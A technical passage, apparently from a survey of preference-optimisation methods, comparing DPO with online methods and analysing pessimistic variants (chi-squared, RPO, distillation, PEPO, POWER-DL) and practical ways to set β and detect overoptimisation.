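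Neither test is conclusive, because two-word summaries also leave a policy much less room to move away from the data, and with ROUGE-L the reward model may have learned the measure badly, which would also prevent any gain. The experiments compare policies after one or two rounds of training, so they explain why online training makes better use of the comparisons but not when either method begins to decline. The online lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across smaller and larger portions of the dataset. Under this account, it would vanish with unlimited data.

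### DPO against PPO and GRPO

Developers usually choose between DPO and a full reinforcement learning algorithm, and the two differ in more than where their responses come from. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on several tasks. On Anthropic's dialogues, PPO's responses won 42% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 and DPO's won 30%, with the rest tied.

They also trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The table includes an iterative form of DPO, in which the policy generates new responses and a learned reward model labels them. All three methods used a model that had already learned to imitate safe responses, and separate models scored the results.

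| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 71.8% | −1.6 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −3.0 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.5 |

DPO training on fresh responses sampled from the current policy nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but the model became less helpful. Such sampling is therefore not enough to make DPO match PPO on every measure.

PPO's advantage also depends on careful tuning. On introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO reduced the success rate of a 34-billion-parameter model from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%. On harder programming contests, PPO reached 22.4% while offline DPO produced no correct programs. That comparison provides little evidence about reward-model exploitation, because PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases and so contained almost no error to exploit.

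The comparison in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. The researchers trained two small Qwen models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into a pair of coordinates for a loudspeaker's equaliser. They built a fixed map of rewards from about 90,000 user reactions, then used it both to create pairs for DPO and as the reward for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online algorithm that reinforces responses that score above the average for their prompt. The table shows how often the models' answers had the required format on a new kind of request.

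| β | DPO, 0.5 billion | DPO, 1.5 billion | GRPO, 0.5 billion | GRPO, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

GRPO had an advantage because it gave any malformed answer the lowest possible reward as soon as the model produced it, whereas DPO received no feedback on malformed answers missing from its preference pairs. Stylianou and colleagues interpret the DPO results as a collapse in which the model forgets the format.

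Some of the failures may instead have occurred because the model never learned the format. The paper also reports 0% for DPO at β = 0, where the loss is constant and training should change nothing. Weak regularisation alone also doesn't explain the larger model's result at β = 1.0. The same map supplied both the rewards and the main measure of quality, so the experiment could not have detected a GRPO policy that exploited errors in the map.

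### The sense in which the analogy holds

Offline and online methods are still statistically analogous. Both learn from the same finite set of comparisons, which leaves the value of many responses uncertain, and both can produce a policy that favours those responses. A bias that all the raters share will also distort both. But the two methods can learn different estimates of the reward. An implicit reward tends to generalise less well than an explicit reward model, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons can correct some of a DPO policy's faults.

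Online and offline overoptimisation behave alike only in that quality rises and then falls. Online training repeatedly samples responses and reinforces those that the reward model overrates. Offline training makes such responses more likely by generalising from its training data, without scoring the new responses. "Exploitation" therefore describes the online process accurately, while the offline process is closer to unchecked extrapolation.

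During an online run, developers can look for overrated answers in the record of sampled responses and their scores. Offline training produces no such record, so they can't see the same errors until they generate responses from a checkpoint and have them judged.

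## Data coverage and pessimism

In the four-response example from Huang and colleagues, the data lacked the information needed to identify the rare best response, B. Choosing the common response A, which the data did support, would still have avoided most of the loss.

Pessimism is a standard remedy in offline reinforcement learning for the avoidable part of this loss. When the data contain little evidence about a response, a pessimistic algorithm values it at the low end of what the data allow. This requires a measure of how much evidence the data contain about a given policy's responses.

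### The coverage coefficient

Suppose that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is then

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y)

which is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses. It equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the four-response example with n = 10, the reference policy gives A 50% of the time, B and C 5% each, and D 40%. A policy that always gives A has a coefficient of 2, and one that always gives B has a coefficient of 20.

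The coefficient matters because it limits how much a reward function's error can grow when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the error in the fitted reward of response y. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ π(y) |e(y)| ≤ √( C(π) · Σ π_ref(y) e(y)² )

The sum on the right is the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, which training on the dataset keeps small. In the example, the wrong reward function is off by 1 for both B and C, so its mean squared error is 0.1. For a policy that always gives A, the average error is then at most √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45, and the actual error is zero. For a policy that always gives C, the limit is 1.41 and the actual error is 1. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, Huang and colleagues apply a similar inequality to the difference between two responses.

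KL divergence is a poor substitute for this coefficient. The policy in the earlier example, which gives a response 10% of the time when the reference policy gives it with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, has a KL divergence of only about 4.3 nats. That is less than in many ordinary runs, but the policy's coverage coefficient is 10¹⁸. The KL divergence stays small because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the possible error depends on the ratio itself.

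### Covering every policy or only one

An algorithm that maximises its fitted reward without accounting for uncertainty may choose any policy for which that reward is too high. To guarantee a good result, the data must therefore cover every policy the model could represent, and the number of comparisons required grows with the largest C(π) among them. Theorists call this condition all-policy concentrability, and DPO requires it.

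A pessimistic algorithm needs only single-policy concentrability, meaning that the data have to cover only the policy one hopes to match. The guarantee holds for all such target policies at once, including the reference policy, whose concentrability coefficient is 1. The trained policy should therefore never be much worse than the model it started from, however poorly the data cover other responses.

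The four-response example shows how different the two requirements are. The coefficient is 2 for always giving A, whatever the value of n, but 2n for always giving B or C, so the coverage that DPO needs worsens in proportion to the size of the dataset.

### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence,

½ Σ π_ref(y) ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )² = ( C(π) − 1 ) / 2

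Penalising this divergence is the same as penalising the coverage coefficient. The DPO derivation requires the policy to determine the rewards, but this penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the policy no longer determines them. The method therefore also keeps a KL penalty, which prevents zeros.

For a penalty of the form Σ π_ref f(z), where z = π(y)/π_ref(y), the best policy satisfies r(y) = β f′(z) plus a constant. The combined penalty has f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, and its derivative is z + log z. The method, chi-squared preference optimisation, therefore differs from DPO only in replacing log z with this sum:

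L = −E[ log σ( βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l) ) ], where φ(z) = z + log z

Here z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. The full method also clips the difference inside σ to the range [−2R, 2R], where R is the largest possible reward.

The extra z limits how far any response's probability can rise. Because probabilities sum to one, at least one response must have a ratio of 1 or less, so its φ is at most 1. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the values of φ for any two responses differ by at most R/β. So φ is at most 1 + R/β for every response. The ratio has the same limit, because φ(z) is at least z when z is at least 1. With log z in place of φ(z), the same argument gives a limit of exp(R/β). The table shows both limits for R = 1.

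| β | Largest ratio with KL alone | Largest ratio with the combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 |

### The four responses under both penalties

Suppose again that neither B nor C appears in the dataset and that training settles on the reward function that wrongly favours C. Both methods use this function, so they differ only in the penalty. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the best policies are as follows.

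| Response | Fitted reward | True reward | Reference | DPO | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 2% |
| **Average true reward** | | | **0.30** | **0.03** | **0.36** |

The chi-squared policy still gives the worthless response C about five times as often as the reference policy does. It performs better because most of D's probability goes to A, for which the data contain good evidence. DPO makes A much less likely, even though A is the better of the two responses in the dataset. Huang and colleagues point out that DPO is lowering the probability of every response in the data here, including preferred ones.

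Comparing the methods at a single β could favour the one with the stronger penalty. When each is at its best setting, the average true reward is 0.34 for DPO, with β near 0.55, and 0.37 for the chi-squared method. The chi-squared method's advantage is therefore mainly that it is more tolerant of the choice of β. It can still overoptimise, and at β = 0.05 its average falls to 0.27, below that of the reference policy.

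### The guarantee and its assumptions

The penalty works because it grows at least as fast as the error it guards against. Let ε² be the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. The fitted reward can overrate a policy by at most about ε√C, while the penalty subtracts about βC. Whatever the value of C,

ε√C − βC ≤ ε² / (4β)

so moving further from the data cannot produce an unlimited false gain. A KL penalty has no such property, because it may grow only with the logarithm of the ratio.

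The full theorem compares the trained policy with any target policy whose coverage coefficient is C. With high probability, and up to a constant factor, the target's lead in average true reward is at most

√(Cs/n) + βC + s/(βn)

where n is the number of comparisons and s collects terms for the range of rewards and the size of the model class. The first term comes from errors in the estimated reward. The second is the cost of too much caution when β is large, and the third is the cost of overoptimisation when β is small. Setting β = √(s/(Cn)) balances them and leaves a gap proportional to √(Cs/n), so halving the gap takes four times as many comparisons.

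This choice of β requires knowing C in advance. If β is set to √(s/n) instead, the gap is proportional to C/√n. Huang and colleagues prove that in some settings a single β achieves the better rate for every target policy, but they do not know how to find it from data.

Extending the example to two prompts shows that no choice of β works well for DPO. With a small β, the loss does not shrink as data accumulate. With a larger β, it shrinks no faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons. At that rate, halving the loss reached with 100 comparisons takes 10,000 comparisons, and halving it again takes 100 million.

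The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy wrote the responses, and that training finds the lowest loss. The model must also be able to represent the best penalised policy, and differences in its implicit reward must stay within a fixed range. The assumption that training finds the lowest loss is strong, given that policies did poorly when trained offline on shuffled data from a successful online run.

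Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is little help in estimating how much data a real model needs. The term s contains a factor of exp(4R), which is about 55 for R = 1 but about 485 million for R = 5. Huang and colleagues regard exponential dependence on R as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, because when one response nearly always wins, the comparisons provide little information about how much better it is.

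The coverage coefficient is also very large for language models. It is never less than the exponential of the KL divergence, so a policy 20 nats from the reference has a coefficient of at least 485 million. With 100,000 comparisons, the theorem guarantees nothing useful about matching that policy. The coefficient ignores similarities between texts, whereas a real model can learn about one summary from a similar one. Some other theories use coefficients that account for this generalisation, but Huang and colleagues say their proof does not seem to extend to them.

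### The experiment on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared their method with DPO on the Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used GPT-4o to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Epochs | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
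| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row shows no difference beyond the margin of error between the new method's best policy and DPO's best. The new method was much less sensitive to a small β or extra epochs, as the theory predicts, but it still overoptimised. At β = 0.05, its win rate fell by about 8 points between two and four epochs.

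These runs also used a modified version of the theorem's loss. Ratios for whole responses can be very large. For example, raising the probability of every token in a 50-token summary by 10% multiplies the summary's probability by about 117. Such ratios made training unstable, so the team replaced z with a power of z and adjusted the weight of log z, choosing the power and the weight by a small search. Five of the six settings in the table used the fourth root of z, which gives a weaker penalty. The team expects a similar guarantee for it, with slower rates.

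DPO received no comparable search. At the same β, the chi-squared policy also stayed much closer to the reference policy, which may explain part of its stability. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show whether the shape of the penalty matters as well as its strength.

### An adversarial reward that becomes a supervised loss

Liu and colleagues implement pessimism by choosing the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. Their policy solves

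max over π, min over r: η ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r)

where L(r) is the usual reward-model loss. The minimisation lowers the reward of the policy's responses, but doing so costs something if it contradicts the comparisons. An unseen response has no comparisons to protect it, so its reward can fall freely and the policy gains little by moving there. The objective subtracts the average reward of a baseline policy because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The coefficient η sets how much weight the adversarial part receives.

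Solving this directly would mean training a policy against a changing reward function. If the maximum and minimum can change places, the problem becomes much simpler. For a fixed reward, the best policy reaches a penalised reward of β log Z, where Z is the normalising constant from the DPO derivation. A baseline response y₀ has the reward β log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) + β log Z. Subtracting it cancels log Z and leaves

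−β log( π(y₀) / π_ref(y₀) )

Since π_ref does not change, minimising this quantity is the same as raising the probability of y₀. Writing the reward-model loss in terms of the policy, as DPO does, gives

L = L_DPO − ηβ E_base[ log π(y₀ | x) ]

Liu and colleagues add a supervised loss to DPO. They use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline, so this loss trains the model to imitate those responses. In their three-response case, the loss favours the policy that always gives the preferred response.

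Their guarantee also needs the data to cover only the target policy. Its coverage coefficient compares a reward function's error on the target policy with its error on the dataset, and takes the worst case over the reward functions the model can represent. This coefficient can therefore be far smaller than C(π) if a model that is accurate on the dataset must also be accurate on similar responses. With N comparisons, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the prompts come from a new source, the gap grows by a factor of at most the largest ratio of a prompt's new probability to its old one.

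Liu and colleagues tested the method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), by repeating the training of two Zephyr models with and without the extra loss.

| Base model | Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 7.28 | 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | RPO | 7.38 | 23.3% |
| Gemma 7B | DPO | 7.69 | 15.4% |
| Gemma 7B | RPO | 7.92 | 15.5% |

On held-out prompts from the training datasets, RPO's win rate against DPO was 56% with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. Each figure rests on 150 prompts and has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither is clearly different from 50%. The extra loss also kept preferred responses much more likely during training. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in this likelihood under DPO to overoptimisation, but it can also fall when a model improves. The benchmark scores are for finished models, so they show a small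 gain in quality but don't show that RPO prevented a decline.

### The dispute over the supervised loss

Swapping the maximum and minimum requires, roughly, that the set of reward functions the model can represent contain a suitable substitute for the average of any two of its members. Linear reward models satisfy this condition, but neural networks generally do not. Huang and colleagues prove that without it, DPO with a supervised loss can fail even when the data cover the target policy well.

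Their counterexample uses the same four responses. Suppose the model can represent only two policies, one for each candidate reward function, and that B and C are missing from the data. The policies agree on the probabilities of A and D but swap those of B and C, so their DPO losses are equal, as are their supervised losses. The supervised term therefore does not steer training away from the policy that mostly gives C.

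The original adversarial objective would avoid that policy because it selects the reward function after the policy is fixed. The least favourable reward function makes C worthless if the policy favours C, and B worthless if it favours B. The best policy therefore favours A. With β = 0.1 and n = 10, it chooses A 83% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.50.

That policy is also the best one for the average of the two reward functions, in which A, B and C all have a reward of ½. If the model could represent this policy, the supervised loss would select it, since it gives the common responses much more probability than either of the other policies does. The dispute is therefore about whether a language model can represent such compromises. A large model can certainly represent this one, but nobody has shown that it can represent the compromise in every case the proof needs. The counterexample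 rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the supervised loss fails in ordinary training.

*Sail into the Headwind*, by Paria Rashidinejad and Yuandong Tian at Meta, raises another objection to this kind of example. Such an example requires training to change the model's parameters for responses absent from the data, which gradient descent may not do. The objection is weaker for language models, because their parameters are shared across responses and changes carry over to unseen ones.

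### Distilling a reward model

Another approach is to give the policy finite targets from a separate reward model. In Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, the motivation is that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity when each pair of responses appears in only one comparison. The remedy is to fit a reward model to the comparisons first, then train the policy to reproduce its differences in reward:

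L = E[ ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β log( π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ) + β log( π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) ) )² ]

The loss is zero when the policy's implicit reward matches the explicit one on every pair. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 2 gives a target log-ratio difference of 20, and a reward difference of 0.1 gives a target of 1, whereas IPO uses the same target for every pair.

Training remains offline because developers can calculate all the rewards in advance. The pairs need no human labels, so they can include a wider range of responses than the preference dataset. Fisch and colleagues prove that with sufficiently diverse pairs, distillation has the same solution as online training against the same reward model. But these extra responses add no human judgements, and the policy will also copy the reward model's errors.

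The pessimistic version of reward-model distillation uses several plausible reward models and maximises the policy's improvement under the least favourable one, which amounts to adding a KL penalty to the distillation loss. In experiments, distillation performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. The result depends on having at least one reasonable reward model in the family, because taking the worst case does not remove a bias that every model has learned.

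### When other models wrote the responses

The chi-squared guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, which is often false. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, so a response may be common in the data but rare under the reference policy, or the reverse. A developer who uses the dataset also cannot calculate the probabilities that those models assigned to the responses.

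Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two errors that can result. The policy may adopt a rare poor response because it won a comparison by chance, or abandon a rare good response because it lost one by chance.

In one constructed case with three responses, the data cover the best response well, and the best available policy is close to the starting model. DPO, IPO and SimPO still have at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 of a possible reward of 1, whatever the setting of β. The same is true of the chi-squared method when β is at most ⅓. Its guarantee does not apply here because the responses did not come from the reference policy. In another case, the starting model is already the best available policy, but a good response is rare in the data. All of these methods, as well as DPO with a supervised loss, can make the model worse by more than 0.1.

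Pessimism about rare responses protects against adopting a poor one, but it gives no reason to keep a good one. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore combine two techniques in their method, POWER-DL. The first replaces the penalty for leaving the reference policy with a bonus for weighted entropy,

H_w(π) = −Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y)

where the weights w(y) are non-negative, and combines it with an adversarially chosen reward. Without a divergence penalty, the policy can learn from a response that the data cover well even if the starting model rarely gives it. They prove that this part competes with the best policy that the data cover. To protect good responses that the data cover poorly, they gradually change the preference labels during training so that untrustworthy comparisons lose their influence.

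The combined method's largest gains over DPO, across several combinations of models and datasets, were 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 points on Arena-Hard, both chat benchmarks. It also maintained or improved performance on school mathematics problems, where DPO and SimPO sometimes made models considerably worse. These results measure both techniques together, so they do not show how much pessimism alone contributed.

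### Agreement within an ensemble

Barla and colleagues measure uncertainty by the disagreement between policies, so they don't need to know who wrote the responses. Their method, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each. The loss is close to DPO's, but with slightly smaller target margins. Apart from a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the L policies gives it.

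For example, suppose two members give three responses the following probabilities.

| Response | First policy | Second policy | Lower value | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 60% | 91% |
| 2 | 29% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| 3 | 1% | 35% | 1% | 2% |

The second policy strongly favours the third response, but this has almost no effect because the first policy does not. A chance pattern in one part of the data is unlikely to recur in the others.

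A small experiment shows why a mismatch between the reference policy and the data can matter. It has three responses. The second has an average reward of 1.5, compared with 1 for the others, and appears in the dataset 93% of the time. When the reference policy has the same distribution as the data, both PEPO and the chi-squared method outperform DPO. When the reference policy is changed to give the second response only 0.025% of the time, PEPO still finds the best response, but the chi-squared method treats it as poorly covered and fails.

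The chi-squared method would have failed here even with the correct average rewards. With β = 0.001 and a reward range of 0.5, its largest possible ratio is 501, so it could produce the best response at most 12.5% of the time. Staying close to the reference policy is pessimistic only when that policy resembles the source of the data.

On UltraFeedback, PEPO also had the highest win rates against the starting model, with each method at its best epoch.

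| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The source of the responses may explain the lead, but the evidence for this comes only from the small experiment, because the language-model experiment did not vary the source.

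PEPO's proof applies only to the tabular setting, in which every response has its own adjustable probability. The required number of policies grows with the logarithm of the number of possible responses. With one prompt, three responses and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 19 policies. For the 10²³⁵ possible texts of 50 tokens, it gives about 3,800, but in the experiments two or three were enough. Too many policies lowered quality because each learned from less data.

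The lowest-probability rule also makes generation harder. To sample exactly from the combined policy, a program draws a response from one member and is more likely to reject it if another member gives it a much lower probability. This can take many attempts when the members disagree, so the main experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time. The ensemble needs little extra memory because the policies share most of their parameters. However, it does not produce a single model that developers can train further.

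The three guarantees have different requirements. The last column of the table shows how the required number of comparisons grows with the target policy's coverage coefficient C. Barla and colleagues calculate this growth for the tabular setting when C is unknown in advance.

| Method | What the proof allows the model to be | Must know the source of responses | Growth with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | General, including neural networks | Yes | C² |
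| DPO with supervised loss | Convex reward class | Yes, at least approximately | C⁴ |
| PEPO | Tabular only | No | C |

PEPO's guarantee has a better dependence on C but a worse dependence on the number of possible responses. No method yet has a comparable guarantee for neural networks when the source of the responses is unknown. Barla and colleagues consider finding one the most important open problem.

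### Preferences without a ranking and biased labels

All these guarantees assume that a single reward explains the labels. Huang and colleagues also study preferences that need not form a ranking, where A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. The natural goal is then a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. They prove that no algorithm can always find such a policy, even with unlimited comparisons and data that cover the policy well. The algorithm would also need to know how the policy fares against responses missing from the data, and without a ranking it cannot infer this from other comparisons.

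Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of their method that works under a stronger condition. For every policy, the data must cover some opponent that does almost as well against that policy as the best opponent does.

Biased labels cause a different problem, because the guarantees treat the reward behind the labels as the true one. In the earlier three-response example, raters overrated a worthless padded response. With unlimited comparisons and β = 0.1, the chi-squared policy has an average true reward of 0.94, compared with 0.21 for DPO. The penalty helps because the reference policy gives the padded response only 1% of the time, so the chi-squared policy cannot raise its probability far.

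This protection is accidental, and following the theory removes it as data accumulate, because more comparisons reduce uncertainty and so justify a smaller β. The chi-squared policy's average true reward is 0.52 at β = 0.01 but only 0.06 at β = 0.005, well below the reference policy's 0.39. At β = 0.005, the policy gives the padded response 94% of the time, which is nearly optimal under the biased labels.

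## Setting, monitoring and limiting offline optimisation in practice

In theory, the best β depends on the number of comparisons and on how well they cover a good policy's responses. Nobody can measure that coverage directly for a language model, so developers choose β by trial and error, together with the learning rate and the number of training steps. They then need a way to tell when a run has overoptimised.

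### How β, learning rate and training time combine

β alone does not determine how far a policy moves. Suppose that training uses one comparison and plain gradient descent. Let T be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, in units chosen so that the log-ratio difference ρ grows at a rate of βσ(−βρ), the size of the DPO loss's slope. Starting from ρ = 0, training reaches the point where

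βρ + exp(βρ) = 1 + β²T

| T | ρ at β = 0.1 | ρ at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 9.2 |

A larger β moves the policy further in a short run because β also multiplies the gradient, but a smaller β moves it further in a long run because its gradient shrinks more slowly. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients, which removes much of the early difference. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps.

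The best β differs between losses partly because they have different slopes and stopping points. At ρ = 0, the hinge loss is twice as steep as the logistic loss, and the squared loss is four times as steep. At β = 0.1, the squared and hinge losses stop widening the gap at ρ = 10, whereas DPO, which uses the logistic loss, has already reached ρ = 21.8 at T = 1,000 in the table.

The choice of β also depends on whether a loss sums or averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. For responses of 100 tokens, averaging divides ρ by 100, so β must be 100 times as large to give the same βρ. Shi and colleagues used sums for DPO and IPO but averages for their hinge loss, which performed better that way.

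Published settings vary widely as a result. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes DPO experiments with β at 5 or 10 and learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Shi and colleagues used peak learning rates 50 to 200 times as high. A β copied from another recipe is therefore a poor guide unless the loss, learning rate and training length also match.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The most direct check for overoptimisation is to save several checkpoints, sample each one's responses to the same held-out prompts, and have a judge compare them with responses from a fixed baseline. The judge should be different from the one that supplied the training labels, and should compare each pair in both orders. Correcting for response length also helps.

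Developers can also use the sampled responses to estimate the KL divergence with little extra computation. A plot of win rate against this divergence shows whether quality is still rising. Developers can put runs with different values of β on the same plot, since they often follow a single curve.

With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 points, so a gap of less than about 9 points between two checkpoints could be due to chance. The highest score also tends to overstate the chosen checkpoint's win rate. If ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, the highest of ten independent measurements will average about 55%. A developer needs a second set of prompts to estimate the chosen checkpoint's win rate without this bias.

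Detecting a true drop of 3 points with 80% probability takes about 4,400 prompts per checkpoint if the measurements are independent. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this number, because a hard prompt tends to lower every checkpoint's score. If the results for two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, half as many prompts are enough.

Scoring each comparison with a win probability instead of a simple win or loss also reduces the standard error of the win rate. Shi and colleagues used a reward model that gave such a probability for each of 433 prompts. If these probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for simple wins and losses.

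When several checkpoints score within one standard error of the best, the one with the smallest KL divergence is the safer choice. The data probably cover its responses better, and it is less likely to have adapted to biases that the judge and the labels share.

### Warning signs in the token probabilities

Judging many checkpoints is expensive, so Shi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the model's probabilities. They tracked the entropy and total probability of the ten most likely next tokens. The entropy is highest when these tokens are equally likely and falls as one comes to dominate.

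In DPO and IPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, entropy rose and then fell. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. Shi and colleagues link this pattern to the declining likelihood of preferred responses.

Suppose a token from the preferred response and one alternative share all the probability. As the preferred token's probability falls from 90% to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. At 10%, the entropy is back to 0.47 bits, because the alternative now dominates. Falling entropy can therefore mean that other tokens have become more likely than those in the preferred responses.

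Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising as performance declined, but the total probability of the top ten tokens fell. If that total drops from 99% to 90%, a 200-token response sampled without restrictions will contain about 20 tokens from outside the top ten instead of 2. Shi and colleagues warn that a model with such a flat distribution can start mixing languages.

Neither measurement needs a judge, so developers can take both throughout a run. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping once entropy falls below a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the task. A request for a random number, for example, calls for high entropy. They found that the curves turn at similar times, but this does not establish how often the signs would give a false alarm.

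A reversal in entropy during a run is better evidence of overoptimisation than low entropy alone, which can occur without damage. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, found that a model had lower entropy after DPO but was more likely to solve competition mathematics problems within a given number of attempts, up to 32.

### Adjusting β for each pair

Several methods aim to make offline training less dependent on a single well-chosen β. In ε-DPO, Lee and colleagues adjust β separately for each pair. They estimate whether training with a slightly smaller or larger β would widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses.

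Training extra models to find out would be too expensive, but the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective offers a shortcut. Dividing β by 1 + ε multiplies every log-ratio by 1 + ε, up to a constant. Lee and colleagues therefore approximate the two neighbouring policies by combining the current logits f with the reference policy's logits f_ref:

- smaller β: (1 + ε)f − εf_ref
- larger β: (1 − ε)f + εf_ref

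The pair's β becomes β/(1 + ε) if the gap widens steadily as β decreases, becomes β/(1 − ε) if the gap widens steadily as β increases, and otherwise stays the same. The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step, so small changes can accumulate. With ε = 0.01, 100 steps that each lowered every pair's β would take the starting β from 0.1 to 0.037.

On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 40.3% for DPO, and 35.6% with Mistral 7B, compared with 26.8%. The DPO figures came from an earlier paper. With Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues, ε-DPO also achieved a higher best win rate than DPO across four initial values of β.

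It is less clear whether the gain comes from choosing β separately for each pair. An earlier method, β-DPO, uses a larger β for pairs with a wide implicit reward margin, whereas ε-DPO tends to do the opposite. Yet both outperformed ordinary DPO on Llama 3 8B, where β-DPO scored 43.4%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing the overall β during training.

### Weighting the comparisons

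Nguyen and colleagues keep β fixed and multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight:

w = ( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) × ( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) )

The weighting gives more influence to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate than the reference policy is, and less to the others. If the reference policy generated the dataset and can produce every response that the current policy can, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy.

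The difficulty is that the weights have high variance. If every token in two 100-token responses is 5% more likely than under the reference policy, the weight is about 17,000, and if every token is 5% less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few pairs could therefore dominate training. Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights, which lowers the variance but biases the estimate. A cap of about 2.7 gave the best win rate in their tests.

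In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was trained for two epochs on Reddit summaries, with a simulated gold model as both labeller and judge. At β = 0.01, all the competing methods except the chi-squared one overoptimised, and performance typically peaked after 30–40% of the data. The weighted version's performance did not decline, and its KL divergence settled at about 30.

This stability resembles early stopping. The dataset's responses became less likely during training, so their weights shrank and the updates became smaller. Small weights also weaken the loss's regularisation, so the method can stop a policy from changing further but can do little to reverse earlier changes.

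On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 judged the weighted version's responses better than the dataset's preferred responses in 74.0% of comparisons, and DPO's in 71.1%, averaged over three runs. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain was only half a point, from 5.8% to 6.3%, and the chi-squared method scored higher, at 6.9%.

### Penalising the reference policy's own answer

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a third response to each comparison. It is the answer that the reference policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token. The method, DPOP (not to be confused with DPO-Positive), adds a penalty on the probability of this answer. The penalty applies only if the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, and its weight is

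max( 0, log π(y_l) − log π(y_w) )

Lowering the probability of an already likely response may help by spreading that probability over the alternatives. This would counteract the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response concentrates probability on the most likely one.

With Llama 3 8B, DPOP had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.8% for DPO and 44.0% for SimPO. With Gemma 2 9B, DPOP scored 78.2% and DPO 66.9%. Sun ranked DPOP's settings by their scores on this benchmark, which probably inflates DPOP's lead. The five best settings for Llama scored from 43.5% to 46.4%, so the weakest of them was below SimPO.

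DPOP's answers were also 8% longer than DPO's with Llama and 4% longer with Gemma. The condition for applying the penalty may contribute to this. Longer texts usually have lower probabilities, so the penalty will apply most often and most strongly when the preferred response is the longer one.

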